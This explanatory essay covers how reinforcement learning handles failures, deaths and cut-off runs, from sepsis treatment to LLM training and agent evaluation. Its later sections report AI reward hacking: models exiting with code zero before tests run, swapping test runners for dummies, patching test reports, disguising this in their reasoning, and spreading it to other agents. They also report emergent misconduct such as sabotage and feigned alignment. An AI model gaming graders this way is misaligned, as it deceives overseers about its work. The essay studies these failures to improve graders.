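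Any finite penalty for failure also sets a level of acceptable risk. In the ten-step task, suppose the penalty is 300 points and a shortcut reaches the finish in two steps. Without discounting, the shortcut is better if its risk of failure is below 2.6%. With a penalty of 3,000 points, the limit is about 0.27%. If failure means someone's death, the designer should calculate this limit before choosing the penalty.

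Some failures don't end the episode. *TW-CRL* (2025) considers *trap states*, which aren't labeled as failures but from which an agent can never reach its goal. A penalty for ending the episode would never apply in these states, so the method is designed to learn a reward that is negative there.

### Limiting the probability of a terminal event

A hard constraint sets the acceptable risk directly:

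*maximize the expected return, subject to: probability of the terminal event ≤ δ*

If δ is 1%, the agent can't always take a shortcut with a 2% risk of failure, however much time it saves. But reducing the risk from 0.9% to 0.1% earns no credit, just as exceeding the survival floor earned none in Huang and Jiang's ventilation rules. The probability also has to be undiscounted, because discounting at γ = 0.99 would count a death at step 100 as 0.37 of a death.

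Deaths can be too rare in the data for a program to estimate their probability well, so designers may constrain a warning sign instead. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) bases its reward for sepsis treatment on organ failure and sets a separate limit on lactate, a substance whose level in the blood rises with the risk of death. Such a limit needs its own rule for deaths, because if it adds up high lactate readings only while the patient is alive, an early death makes the limit easier to satisfy.

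### Finding treatments that lead to a dead end

Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021), in *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, took a different approach and looked for treatments to avoid. They define a *dead-end* as a state from which death is certain whatever treatment follows. Their main model has a reward of −1 if the patient dies and 0 otherwise, with no discounting. The best possible return after treatment *a* in state *s*, written *Q_D(s, a)*, is therefore minus the lowest achievable probability of death. The rule for choosing treatments is:

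*probability of choosing treatment a ≤ 1 + Q_D(s, a)*

If a treatment leaves an 80% chance of death even with the best later care, its *Q_D* is −0.8 and the program can choose it at most 20% of the time. A second model, with a reward of +1 for recovery, provides a check. Neither model includes rewards for comfort, cost or organ function, so improvements in those cannot make up for a death.

Fatemi and colleagues applied the method to 19,611 sepsis patients in MIMIC-III, the database that the ventilation studies used. At 24 hours before death, it flagged more than 12% of the treatments given to patients who died, with a false positive rate of 0.6%. They interpret these as treatments that reduced the chance of survival, but I don't think the records can establish that. Doctors may give aggressive treatments because a patient is already dying, and Fatemi and colleagues leave separating cause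 from effect to later work.

The rule can't guide the choice of treatment at a true dead-end, because the limit for every treatment there is zero. Fatemi and colleagues warn against using the flags alone to deny patients care. The method also doesn't determine which of the safer treatments is best, so a doctor or another objective is still needed to choose among them.

### When the person dies and the agent carries on

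In Martin and colleagues' work, death is the end of the agent, while in the intensive care studies it is the patient who dies. The run in those studies stops because the patient's record stops, so a single terminal reward can cover both the patient's death and the end of the run. It can't cover both for an agent that looks after many people.

A program might schedule home visits for 20 patients over 30 days and lose a point for every emergency call. If a patient who calls every other day on average dies on day 10, the program avoids losing about 10 points over the remaining 20 days and keeps scheduling visits for the other 19 patients. A penalty of 1,000 points for ending the run would have no effect, because the run hasn't ended. The designer has to record the death as an event within the run and penalize it there. A 10-point penalty would only offset the points gained from the death. To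 discourage risks to patients' lives, the penalty would have to be much larger, as with the weight on deaths in a composite outcome.

An episode can also end while the patient is fine. For example, handing the patient over to a nurse ends the agent's work on the case and may be the best action available. Applying a penalty large enough for a death to every ending would discourage that handover.

A patient can also die after the episode ends. The baseline reward in *medR* gives +100 when a patient leaves intensive care alive, even if that patient dies a week later. The paper does not use deaths within 90 days because a program penalized for a death 60 days after discharge might wrongly learn to keep stable patients in intensive care. That is a fair concern about deaths unrelated to the treatment, but ending the count at discharge lets a program earn the full bonus by discharging a patient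 too early. Counting deaths within 30 days of admission, whether before or after discharge, would catch many of these cases, though it would also include some deaths that intensive care could not have prevented.

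## Training on runs that were cut off before they finished

A simulated walking robot's run ends if the robot falls over. The training program may also stop the run at a limit, such as 1,000 steps, while the robot is still standing. A run stopped by an outside limit is a *cut-off run*. It is a case of censoring, because the robot could have earned more rewards or fallen later.

### Two learning targets

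The learning target for a step is normally the reward plus a discounted estimate of the next state's value. For the last step, the target is the reward alone if the run reached a terminal state, but it should keep the estimate if a limit stopped the run. Researchers call this use of an estimate in place of unobserved future rewards *bootstrapping*.

Suppose a robot gains 1 point per step for walking, never falls, and can't tell one moment of walking from another. At γ = 0.99, walking is worth 100 points. Now suppose the program stops every run after 100 steps and treats the stop as an ending. One step in 100 then has a target of 1, and the other 99 have a target of 1 + 0.99*v*, so the estimated value *v* settles where:

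*v = 1 + 0.99 × 0.99 × v*, which gives *v* ≈ 50

That is the value walking would have if the robot had a 1% chance of dying at every step. If another action ended the run for a single reward of 60, the robot would choose it over walking, which is actually worth 100.

With penalties, the same mistake makes continuing look better than it is. If every step loses a point, carrying on forever is worth −100, but the program's estimate is −50. An agent that can quit for a penalty of 60 should quit, but it carries on because the estimate leaves out the penalties after the time limit.

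Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues give the standard account of this distinction in *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017). They trained a simulated hopping robot on runs of only 200 steps. With bootstrapping at the limit, it learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. *Learning to Locomote* (2020) also reports significant improvements from bootstrapping, especially for two simulated robots whose runs often reach the limit.

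Bootstrapping is the wrong choice when the limit is part of the task. The last target should then be the reward alone, but the agent has to know how much time is left. Pardo and colleagues show this in a small grid where one goal is worth 50 points, another is worth 20, each move loses a point, and a run lasts three steps. An agent that wasn't told the remaining time always headed for the nearest goal, even when it was too far away to reach. When told the remaining time, an agent stayed put if neither goal was in range. A third agent bootstrapped at the limit and headed for the more rewarding goal, which is right only if the limit won't apply after training.

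The hopping robot shows the same difference. When it had information about its 300-step limit, it learned to throw itself forward just before the end. This adds distance before the run stops, but the robot would fall if the run continued.

Gym, the library Pardo and colleagues used, treated a timeout as a termination by default, and they had to remove that feature. Its successor, Gymnasium, returns two flags after each step, with *terminated* marking a true ending and *truncated* marking a cut-off. A training program that merges them into a single "done" signal repeats the error of treating a cut-off as a true ending.

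Bootstrapping also depends on a good estimate. It assumes that a stopped run would have continued like other runs from the same state, just as the Kaplan–Meier method assumes that censored patients resemble the rest. If no training run gets past a certain point, there is no data to correct a wrong estimate of what happens after it.

### When a language model runs out of room

Language models learn to solve math problems by writing answers that a program checks. Long answers take a lot of compute, so trainers limit the number of tokens (words or pieces of words) in each one. Agents that use tools can also run out of steps or time.

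A common training method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), has no value estimates, so it can't bootstrap. It samples a group of answers to the same problem and computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from that answer's reward. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

A trainer who uses GRPO can score a cut-off answer as a failure, leave it out of the update (*masking*), or add a penalty that grows with length. The table applies these rules to ten answers, of which 4 are right, 3 are wrong and 3 are cut off. A right answer gets 1 point and a wrong one 0. (GRPO usually also divides each advantage by the spread of rewards, which doesn't change its sign.)

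| Treatment of cut-off answers | Group average | Right | Wrong | Cut off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scored 0, like wrong answers | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| Masked, but still in the average as 0 | 0.40 | +0.60 | −0.40 | No update |
| Masked and left out of the average | 0.57 | +0.43 | −0.57 | No update |
| Scored 0, with a length penalty of 1 | 0.10 | +0.90 | −0.10 | −1.10 |

The trainer can also save an unfinished answer and let the model resume it in a later round, so many answers that would have been cut off finish normally. But the first part of a resumed answer comes from an older version of the model, and an answer that would never finish still needs a final limit.

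The case for masking is that a cut-off answer may contain sound reasoning that needed more length to finish. *DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, introduced masking for this reason under the name *overlong filtering*. The filtering raised a model's accuracy from 30% to 36% on the 2024 AIME, a US high-school math competition.

*DAPO* also gives long answers a graded penalty, which raised accuracy from 38% to 41% when added after another change. The penalty is zero up to 16,384 tokens and then grows steadily to 1 point at 20,480, where the answer is cut off. Right answers get 1 point and wrong ones −1, so a right answer of 18,432 tokens scores 0.5. A short wrong answer scores −1 and a cut-off one −2, so a model that can't solve a problem scores higher by guessing quickly than by reaching the token limit.

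For agents that fix software, Golubev, Trofimova and colleagues (2025), in *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning*, based the penalty on steps instead of tokens:

*penalty = (steps taken − threshold) ÷ (maximum steps − threshold)*

The penalty applies once a run reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 40 steps and a maximum of 80, a fix that takes 60 steps scores 0.5 instead of 1. The agent's success rate on a standard set of software problems rose from 20% to 39% during training, but that increase reflects the whole method, not the penalty alone.

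Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025), another software agent, masks any run that reaches the maximum length, the maximum number of steps or a 20-minute timeout. An agent can find a correct fix by chance, never submit it, and keep editing unrelated files until it reaches a limit. The tests may still pass, so without masking, training would reward the pointless edits too. This is almost the reverse of the reason for masking math answers. Together AI reports that, in a comparison with a smaller model, masking prevented or delayed a collapse in reward.

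During training with this rule, the agent wrote less at each step and took more steps. Together AI interprets this as the agent spreading its reasoning better over the task. Average steps would also rise if more runs were approaching the limit, so the share of cut-off runs is more useful to track.

### The hazard in masking

*Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) splits a model's success rate into two factors:

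*overall success = share of runs that finish × success among finished runs*

In the table's example, that is 0.70 × 0.57 = 0.40. Masking cut-off runs and leaving them out of the average trains the model only on the second factor, success among finished runs. If the model learned to let all of its failing attempts run until they were cut off, the ten attempts would be 4 right, none wrong and 6 cut off. The model would meet the training target, with success among finished runs rising from 57% to 100%, but overall success would still be 40%.

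The incentive is also visible in a single attempt. An attempt that is going to fail gets an advantage of −0.57 if it finishes and no update if it reaches the limit. The update rule creates this incentive whenever the model can influence whether it reaches the limit and at least one other attempt in the group succeeds. If no attempt succeeds, every finished answer's score equals the average, so the update doesn't push the model in either direction.

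Keeping cut-offs in the average reduces the hazard but doesn't remove it. Training still favors being cut off over giving a wrong answer, because a cut-off run gets no update while a wrong answer gets an advantage of −0.40. But right answers keep an advantage of +0.60 even after all the wrong ones have turned into cut-offs, so training continues to favor finishing with a right answer. If the average excludes cut-offs, every finished answer at that point is right, all advantages are zero, and learning stops with 60% of runs unfinished. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026), which trains research agents, and *Video-o3* (2026), which trains a model to search long videos, both mask cut-offs but keep them in the average.

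Zhou, Mang and colleagues (2026), in *EasyPPO*, proved a similar result for PPO, a method that does estimate values, using a second network called the critic. If training leaves cut-off runs out of the updates to both the model and an accurate critic, it maximizes success among finished runs. If only the model's updates leave them out, the average update becomes:

*gradient of success among finished runs + (success among finished runs − overall success) × gradient of log(share that finish)*

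A gradient is the direction of change in the model that raises a quantity fastest. The second term pushes the model to finish more often, and its weight in the example is 0.57 − 0.40 = 0.17. The proof treats each answer as a single action, and Zhou and colleagues note that the result may not hold when training assigns credit token by token.

### What happened in practice

In the *Skywork* experiments, which used a limit of about 8,000 tokens, masking cut-off answers and leaving them out of the average steadily increased the share of answers that were cut off. Accuracy among finished answers rose, but overall training accuracy fell, which the report describes as apparently "a form of reward hacking". Masking cut-off answers but keeping them in the average gave results between those of full masking and no masking.

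Zhou and colleagues found a more extreme case when they trained a model on programming problems with a limit of 32,768 tokens. The share of cut-off answers approached 100% when they masked both kinds of update. Cut-offs also rose when they repeated the comparison on math problems. In *UloRL* (2025), masking made answers grow rapidly, and in *VL Norm* (2025) it produced the longest answers of the methods compared. By contrast, *PAEC* (2026) gave cut-off answers no positive reward, and their share fell from about a tenth.

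None of these experiments shows a model stalling selectively on the problems it would otherwise get wrong, so that remains a prediction. The extra cut-offs may instead occur because longer answers are often better and masking removes the penalty for running over the limit. The *Skywork* results fit this explanation. All three versions were equally accurate when they had about 32,000 tokens, enough for most answers to finish, so many of the extra cut-offs were probably answers that needed more room. A direct test would resume cut-off runs from early and late in training under a much higher limit. If the late ones succeeded far less often, and the model had not become worse overall, selective stalling would be a more likely explanation.

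Agents can stall even without masking. *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents* (2026) describes a household agent that had to cool a mug. It kept trying to go where it already was, and 31 of its 50 steps returned "Nothing happens." Another agent, trained with a penalty for repeated observations, finished in eight steps. More time would probably not have helped the first agent, so dropping its run would make the agent look better than it is.

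### Which treatment works best

Whether it is better to mask cut-off runs or penalize them seems to depend on how tight the length limit is. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compared the two at four limits. Masking clearly helped at 8,000 tokens, where about 30% of answers initially exceeded the limit. It helped less at 16,000 and made almost no difference at 24,000. At 32,000, penalizing was better, scoring 48.0% against 45.1% for masking on one set of programming problems. The advantage remained when both models had 64,000 tokens at test time.

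The *Skywork* report found no benefit from masking even with an 8,000-token limit, although about 40% of the model's answers were cut off at first. Scoring cut-offs as failures shortened the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 with similar accuracy, and the model could still learn to write longer answers when the limit later increased. The two projects started from different models, which may explain the disagreement.

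Masking only the model's updates does not fully solve the problem either. When Zhou and colleagues ran that method three times on programming problems, two of the runs collapsed. On math, its best score was 60.7%, compared with 64.1% for ordinary PPO without masking. Their full method, which also changes how the critic learns from noisy rewards, reached 65.5%, though each math score comes from one training run.

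Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Training Bottlenecks*, masked only some cut-off answers. They never masked an answer they judged incorrect, or one whose last 128 tokens repeated the previous 128, and they masked the rest at random with a set probability. With full masking, accuracy rose quickly and then fell, while with partial masking it was more stable and ended higher. But masking at a rate of 30% made answers grow longer about as fast as full masking did, so a low rate doesn't keep length under control.

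Length penalties have side effects too. In a group with 2 right answers, 3 wrong and 5 cut off, the last rule in the table gives an average reward of −0.3. The wrong answers then have an advantage of +0.3, so training makes them more likely. *Towards Flash Thinking via Decoupled Advantage Policy Optimization* (2025) fixes this by capping wrong answers' advantages at zero. *VL Norm* found that a graded penalty produced the shortest answers and limited performance, while *UloRL* found it no better than scoring cut-offs as wrong.

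*Beyond the Verdict* (2026) uses a narrower penalty for an agent that judges code. It applies only to long runs that score at least 0.9, and only when at least a quarter of the group shares the top score, so rare successes on hard problems are not penalized. The penalty reduced timeouts and avoided a late fall in reward. When a penalty applied throughout training, the median run shrank from 17,200 tokens to 12,900, and success fell from 62.3% to 59.1%.

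### Reporting success when some runs are cut off

Suppose a test has 100 runs, of which 40 succeed, 30 fail and 30 are cut off. The success rate depends on what would have happened to those 30 runs:

| Assumption about the 30 cut-off runs | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None would have succeeded | 40 of 100 = 40% |
| They would have succeeded as often as finished runs | 40 of 70 = 57% |
| No assumption | Between 40% and 70% |

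The agent succeeds within the limit in exactly 40% of runs, and this figure requires no assumptions. The range applies only to how often it would succeed with unlimited time. Reporting 57% without mentioning the cut-offs is wrong for success within the limit, and it is right for success with unlimited time only if the 30 cut-off runs would have succeeded at the same rate as the rest.

The way cut-offs are counted can change which agent looks better. If another agent has 45 successes, 45 failures and 10 cut-offs, its success rate is higher than the first agent's when cut-offs count as failures (45% against 40%) and lower when they are dropped (50% against 57%). Without assumptions about how the cut-off runs would have ended, its success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 55%. That range lies inside the first agent's range, so the results can't show which agent would do better with more time.

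*Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) compares two methods in a test where one reached the length limit on 41.9% of questions and the other on 35.5%. The test made the model answer anyway, so no results were missing, but the paper acknowledges that the comparison mixes answer quality with the cut-off rate.

Resuming a random sample of the cut-off runs can narrow the range. If 10 of the 30 continue under a higher limit and 3 succeed, the estimated success rate for all 100 runs is (40 + 9)/100, or 49%. This estimate is rough because only ten runs were resumed, but it is based on evidence rather than an assumption.

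### Who controls the cut-off

How to handle cut-off runs in training depends on whether the limit that stopped them is part of the task, whether the agent can influence the cut-off, and whether these runs were more or less likely to succeed than others.

| Situation | In training | In reporting |
|---|---|---|
| The limit is part of the task, such as a user who will wait ten minutes | Score cut-offs as failures and show the agent the time left | Success within the limit |
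| An outside event stops runs at random, such as a server restart | Bootstrap, resume or mask | Dropping them is fair, if the report gives their number |
| An outside cause stops harder runs more often, such as slow test software on large projects | Resume or raise the limit, or bootstrap from a reliable estimate | The full range, or an estimate from resumed runs |
| The agent can bring about the cut-off, for example by looping | Score cut-offs as failures or use a graded penalty | Success within the limit, with the share cut off |

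Whether a run reaches a fixed token limit depends on how much the model writes, so reaching it is not an outside event, even though the designer sets the limit. Most cut-offs in language-model training therefore belong in the last row. *Goal-Directed Search Outperforms Goal-Agnostic Memory Compression in Long-Context Memory Tasks* (2025) treats them that way, giving −1 to a search agent that uses up its turns without submitting an answer.

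Scoring cut-off answers as failures penalizes sound answers that need more tokens, and the simplest remedy is a higher limit. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) set its limit at about 16,000 tokens so that fewer than 10% of answers would exceed it at the start of training. With so few cut-offs, counting them all as failures gives a success rate less than 10 percentage points below the rate from counting them all as successes. If the share of cut-off answers grows during training, the trainer can raise the limit for a sample of runs and check whether the extra length produces correct answers.

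## Evaluating AI agents that can end or leave a task

A language model can reach a token limit only by writing a lot, but many agents have easier ways to end a task. A coding agent can stop the program that tests its work, a customer-service agent can give an answer that makes the customer leave, and almost any agent can decline a task. Some scoring rules count these exits as successes. This is worse than masking a cut-off run, because the agent gains from the exit instead of just avoiding a loss. Economists have measured how US job-training centers used the same opportunity in the 1980s.

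### Job-training centers that chose the exit date

The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded training for poor Americans at more than 620 local centers. The Department of Labor let the centers decide whom to admit and how to train them, and judged each center by its results. In the program's first decade, the most important measure was the share of trainees who had a job on the day their center officially closed their case. A center that beat its yearly target, such as 64%, received extra money.

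Closing a case ended the observation, so a center could gain by choosing when to close it. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that under an earlier program with no deadline, some centers kept people on their books for two or three years after last contact. The department therefore required centers to close a case after 90 days without training services. It allowed the 90 days to give staff time to help people find work.

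The deadline still let centers choose when to close a case. Their best strategy was to close a trainee's case immediately if the trainee had a job, since the trainee might lose it, and otherwise to keep the case open until the trainee found a job or the 90 days ran out. Courty and Marschke's *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives* (2004) found this pattern in records from a national study of the program. In their chapter in Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues' *The Performance of Performance Standards* (2011), they report that the timing raised the employment rate from 47.0% to 58.3%.

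Some of those 11.3 points came from real jobs that people found after training. But a trainee who worked for one week of the 90 days could count the same as one who stayed employed, because the center could close the case during that week. About a quarter of the trainees who had a job on their closing date no longer had it three months later.

Centers also timed exits around the end of the fiscal year, when they usually had some unemployed trainees whose cases they had not yet closed. If a center has closed *N* cases this year, *E* of them with a job, and its target is *S*, the number of unemployed trainees it can still release without missing the target is:

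*E ÷ S − N*

Suppose a center has closed 200 cases, 136 of them with a job, and its target is 64%. It can release 12 of its 30 remaining unemployed trainees this year and still meet the target, then hold the other 18 until next year. If only 120 of the 200 had jobs, the center would miss the target anyway, so it would release all 30 now to keep them from counting against next year's result. With 150 employed, it would also release all 30, because it would still be above 64%. Courty and Marschke likewise found that centers released unemployed trainees sooner at the end of the year when they were far above or far below the target.

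The practice seems to have hurt trainees. Training raised earnings less at the centers that timed exits the most, and less for people who were in training in June, the last month of the fiscal year. Centers were also more likely to cut training short in June. Courty and Marschke conclude that managing exit dates took staff time away from training. The comparison between centers is weaker evidence than the June results, since a badly run center might both train people poorly and focus more on its score.

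In 1990 the department began to replace these measures with ones based on the three months after a case closed. Courty and Marschke asked administrators how they had responded. Nine of the 11 who answered that part of the survey said case managers began keeping track of people until the three months ended. Some centers paid for childcare or transportation, and some pressed employers to keep people on until the third month. All the administrators said they contacted no one after that.

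The change made the date harder to exploit, partly because some of the new measures covered the whole three months instead of a single day. But the center still decided when the three months began. Measuring everyone a fixed number of days after enrollment would have removed that choice.

### A program that stops before its tests

When a program ends, it returns a number called an exit code, and zero conventionally means success. Some automated graders run an agent's code and the tests in the same process and treat an exit code of zero as a pass. If the agent's code ends that process with a zero before the tests have recorded any failures, the grader reports the same result as it would for a correct program, so the early exit silently satisfies the target.

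Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, built a stricter grader to measure the difference. It calls the agent's function directly and compares each returned answer with the right one. A program that stops early returns no answer, so it fails.

Four small open models were trained on 1,461 hard programming problems, with the ordinary grader supplying rewards and the strict one used only for checking. When the instructions described the early exit and two other tricks, the pass rate on the ordinary grader rose while the rate on the strict grader stayed near zero. Instructions that prohibited the tricks delayed and reduced their use but did not prevent it.

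The models also cheated when their instructions didn't mention the tricks and they had learned of them only from documents in earlier training. Two of the four models, Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B, came to rely mainly on the early exit. An AI judge read the reasoning that accompanied their cheating and found that it hid or disguised the trick in nearly every case. Someone monitoring only the reasoning would therefore have missed most of the cheating, but the strict grader caught it without using the reasoning.

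### Whether cheating on tests leads to other misconduct

An early exit does limited damage if the model cheats only on tests. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reports a more worrying result. The researchers gave models information about test-cheating tricks, either in the prompt or through synthetic documents that resembled ordinary training text, and then trained the models on coding tasks from Anthropic's production training where the tricks worked.

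The models that learned to cheat also behaved badly on unrelated evaluations. They cooperated with malicious people, sabotaged work, and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this kind of spread *emergent misalignment*. Yudelson and Ivanov's *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes it as strong and consistent across all of Anthropic's evaluations, and lists three remedies that worked: preventing the cheating, giving the model varied safety training, and *inoculation prompting*, which tells the model that cheating is acceptable during training so that it doesn't learn to cheat as disobedience.

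Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's training methods or its models' weights, so the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open training methods and model weights. Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, used two sizes of Olmo 3 and two of GPT-OSS. In one version, the prompt described the tricks and told the models not to use them, but all four learned to cheat under most training settings. In another version, the models learned about the tricks from about 70,000 synthetic documents, and only the Olmo models learned to cheat.

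The spread to other misconduct was much less consistent. Golechha and colleagues averaged the rate of misaligned behavior over six tests. In the document version, the models that learned to cheat scored between 5.7% and 12.8%. Most of the increase came from a single test of whether the model would frame a colleague. The model with the 12.8% average failed that test 65% of the time, which accounts for nearly 11 of the 12.8 points. The same model's score also drifted upward in a comparison run where cheating was impossible.

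The documents may explain part of the effect. Two of the four models became more misaligned after reading them, before any training on coding tasks. Anthropic's researchers had found no such increase.

Yudelson and Ivanov left out the documents and hints. They trained Kimi K2.5 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS model on a varied set of coding tasks and let them discover the tricks. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning. In one environment where the designers thought no single trick would always work, it replaced the program that ran the tests with a dummy that always returned a success code. The models also cheated on tasks unlike those in training, such as a chess game against a strong engine, although they often gave up after trying one trick.

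Both models scored about zero on the six tests from Anthropic's study, except that Kimi sometimes failed the test of whether a model disrupts monitoring, both before and after training. Yudelson and Ivanov then tried to provoke misalignment by telling the models during training that cheating was evil, and still found almost no change. Training the models directly on examples of insecure code did make them misaligned. But Yudelson and Ivanov concede that their own training may have been too short or poorly tuned, and nearly all of it was on software tasks.

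All three studies show that models learn to exploit a faulty grader. Whether they also learn worse behavior seems to depend on the model and on the text about cheating it has been given. Designers have enough reason to fix the grader either way, because a false pass is a wrong result even when the model behaves well elsewhere.

### When one agent copies another

A false pass can mislead other agents too. Hu and colleagues used two of their cheating models as sources of example programs. One relied on early exits, and the other usually added a file that made the testing software report failures as passes. They showed other models several passing programs from one source and then gave those models new problems. The table shows how often those models cheated on the new problems after seeing ten examples.

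| Model that saw the examples | Source used early exits | Source changed the test reports |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.6% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19.1% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14.7% | 76.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 15.6% | 40.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 12.1% | 17.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 3.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.4% |

Early exits spread less, probably because a bare command to stop looks irrelevant to the problem, while the extra file looks like a normal part of a software project. The low rates in the bottom rows are only partly reassuring because, with the second source, GPT-5.5 went on to cheat in 15% to 25% of the cases where it failed its first attempt and received the grader's error messages.

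Hu and colleagues also asked whether cheating would persist if each agent learned from the agent before it. Suppose each one sees *k* passing programs. Let θ be the chance that it cheats when exactly one of them is a cheat, and *u* the chance that it passes when none are. While cheats are rare, their share of passing programs is multiplied at each step by:

*R = k × θ ÷ u*

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying a cheat, *R* is 0.63 on problems agents pass 80% of the time, so cheating dies out. On problems they pass only 25% of the time, *R* is 2, so the share of cheats doubles at each step. Cheating spreads on hard problems because few honest passes dilute it. In the experiments, early exits became more common along chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents working on hard problems, and the comments justifying those exits became more persuasive.

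False passes also affected which agent got the work. Several models that assigned tasks chose an agent more often when it cheated than when it didn't, even though they did not cheat themselves. Asking agents to review their own code reduced cheating in every model tested, but most still cheated sometimes.

### Customers who leave

A customer-service agent can't close the customer's browser, but its answers affect whether the customer stays. Many companies count it as a success when a customer leaves silently, and some charge for it. Intercom charges $0.99 for each of Fin's assumed resolutions, the same as for a confirmed one, even if the customer left in frustration.

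Under one setting, Fin asks for more information when a customer requests a person. If the customer then stops replying without supplying it, the conversation still counts as resolved. Intercom limits the rule in other ways. It cancels the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation for more help, and it doesn't count a conversation in which the customer ignores a clarifying question. It also doesn't charge when Fin detects frustration and passes the customer to a person. So Intercom earns $0.99 if a frustrated customer leaves without Fin detecting the frustration, but nothing if Fin detects it and passes the customer to a person.

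HubSpot counts a conversation as resolved if its agent shared a source, such as a help article, or took an action, and no qualifying handoff to a person followed within 72 hours. A conversation would meet that definition even if the customer read the article, found it useless and gave up. Atlassian's *About customer service agent resolutions* has a stricter definition, which requires the agent to give a complete answer and a language model acting as a judge to find that the conversation was resolved.

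Zendesk previously counted a resolution after 72 hours of inactivity if an AI check had found the agent's reply relevant. Zendesk's *Announcing changes to AI agent reporting* (2026) distinguishes *verified* resolutions, where further signals confirm that the outcome was complete and satisfactory, from *contained* ones, where the agent handled the request without human involvement or any follow-up. Zendesk's headline rate counted only verified resolutions as successes until May 2026, when it began to include contained ones, and Zendesk tells customers that their rate may rise. It still charges only for verified resolutions, and it displays the two kinds separately.

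Suppose an agent handles 1,000 chats. Customers confirm that their problem is solved in 500 and stop replying in 300, and the agent passes the other 200 to a person. The resolution rate is 80% if silence counts as success and 50% if it doesn't. If the company using the agent follows up and finds that 40% of the silent customers had their problem solved, the rate is (500 + 120) ÷ 1,000, or 62%. If the company pays $0.99 per resolved chat and silence counts as success, it would pay about $178 for the 180 silent chats where the problem remained.

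Follow-up is incomplete because some people won't reply. Suppose the company contacts 100 of the silent customers and 60 answer, of whom 24 (40%) say their problem was solved. If none of the other 40 had their problem solved, the share among the 100 is 24%, and if all of them did, it is 64%. The overall rate could then be anywhere from 57% to 69%, before allowing for chance in the choice of the 100, which is still a much narrower range than 50% to 80%.

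The rate that counts silence as success, 80% here, can also rise when the service gets worse. Suppose the company hides the button for reaching a person, and 100 of the 200 customers who would have used it give up instead. That rate rises to 90%. The confirmed rate stays at 50%, and up to 100 people lose help they would otherwise have received.

None of these definitions shows that a company has trained its agent to drive customers away. Companies also have reasons to care about unhappy customers, who may stop buying. Public services have less of that pressure. *Due Process on Hold* (2026) studied call centers for SNAP, the US food-benefit program, where an average of 54.5% of callers hung up before reaching anyone. The standard mathematical model of a call center assumes that these callers never return, so every caller who leaves shortens the line for the rest. But people who need food benefits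 are likely to call again, and even those the center helps must return later to renew their benefits.

The seller often supplies the judge that decides whether a silent chat was a success. Fin's *Resolution Rate vs. Deflection Rate*, an Intercom marketing page, warns of "an inherent conflict of interest" when a company's AI grades its own work and the grade determines the bill. Intercom has an interest in criticizing its competitors, but the point is right. A buyer can check the grades by having its own staff review a random sample of the chats it paid for.

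### Refusing and saying "I don't know"

An agent can also end a task by declining it, which automatically meets a target such as "no harmful answers" or "no false statements" because the agent gives no answer. Suppose a model takes a 100-question test and has a 95% chance of being right on each of 40 questions and a 30% chance on each of the other 60. The table shows the expected results if it answers every question, only the 40 it knows well, or none.

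| | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Accuracy when it answers | Right minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 56 | 44 | 0 | 56% | 12 |
| Answers only the 40 | 38 | 2 | 60 | 95% | 36 |
| Never answers | 0 | 0 | 100 | – | 0 |

Counting only right answers rewards guessing, because a wrong answer scores the same as "I don't know". Counting only errors gives a perfect score to a model that never answers. Measuring accuracy only on the questions a model answers has a similar flaw, since the model could answer just the one it is surest of and score close to 100%.

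A penalty for wrong answers lets the designer choose how sure the model should be. If a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *c* points, then answering is worthwhile when the chance of being right is above:

*c ÷ (1 + c)*

A penalty *c* of 1 point for a wrong answer makes the threshold 50%, and a penalty of 9 points makes it 90%. If not answering also harms the user, for instance because they have to act today, the designer can subtract *a* points for "I don't know", which lowers the threshold to (*c* − *a*) ÷ (1 + *c*). The penalty *a* has to be smaller than *c*, or the model should always guess.

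Safety tests have the same weakness. When Golechha and colleagues adapted Anthropic's tests for open models, they found the original graders had marked some gibberish and confused replies as misaligned. They corrected this by telling a new grader to mark gibberish, confusion and deflection as "aligned". This was a reasonable way to avoid false alarms, but a model that produced only gibberish would get a perfect score on those tests. A buyer comparing models would therefore need a third category for replies that show neither alignment nor misalignment.

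An agent that reviews other agents' work can make its record on cheating look good by rejecting too much. If it rejected everything, its record would be perfect but it would be useless. Hu and colleagues tested separate reviewing agents that accepted or rejected each program. These blocked most of the cheating, but even the reviewers that let through almost none rejected some genuine solutions.

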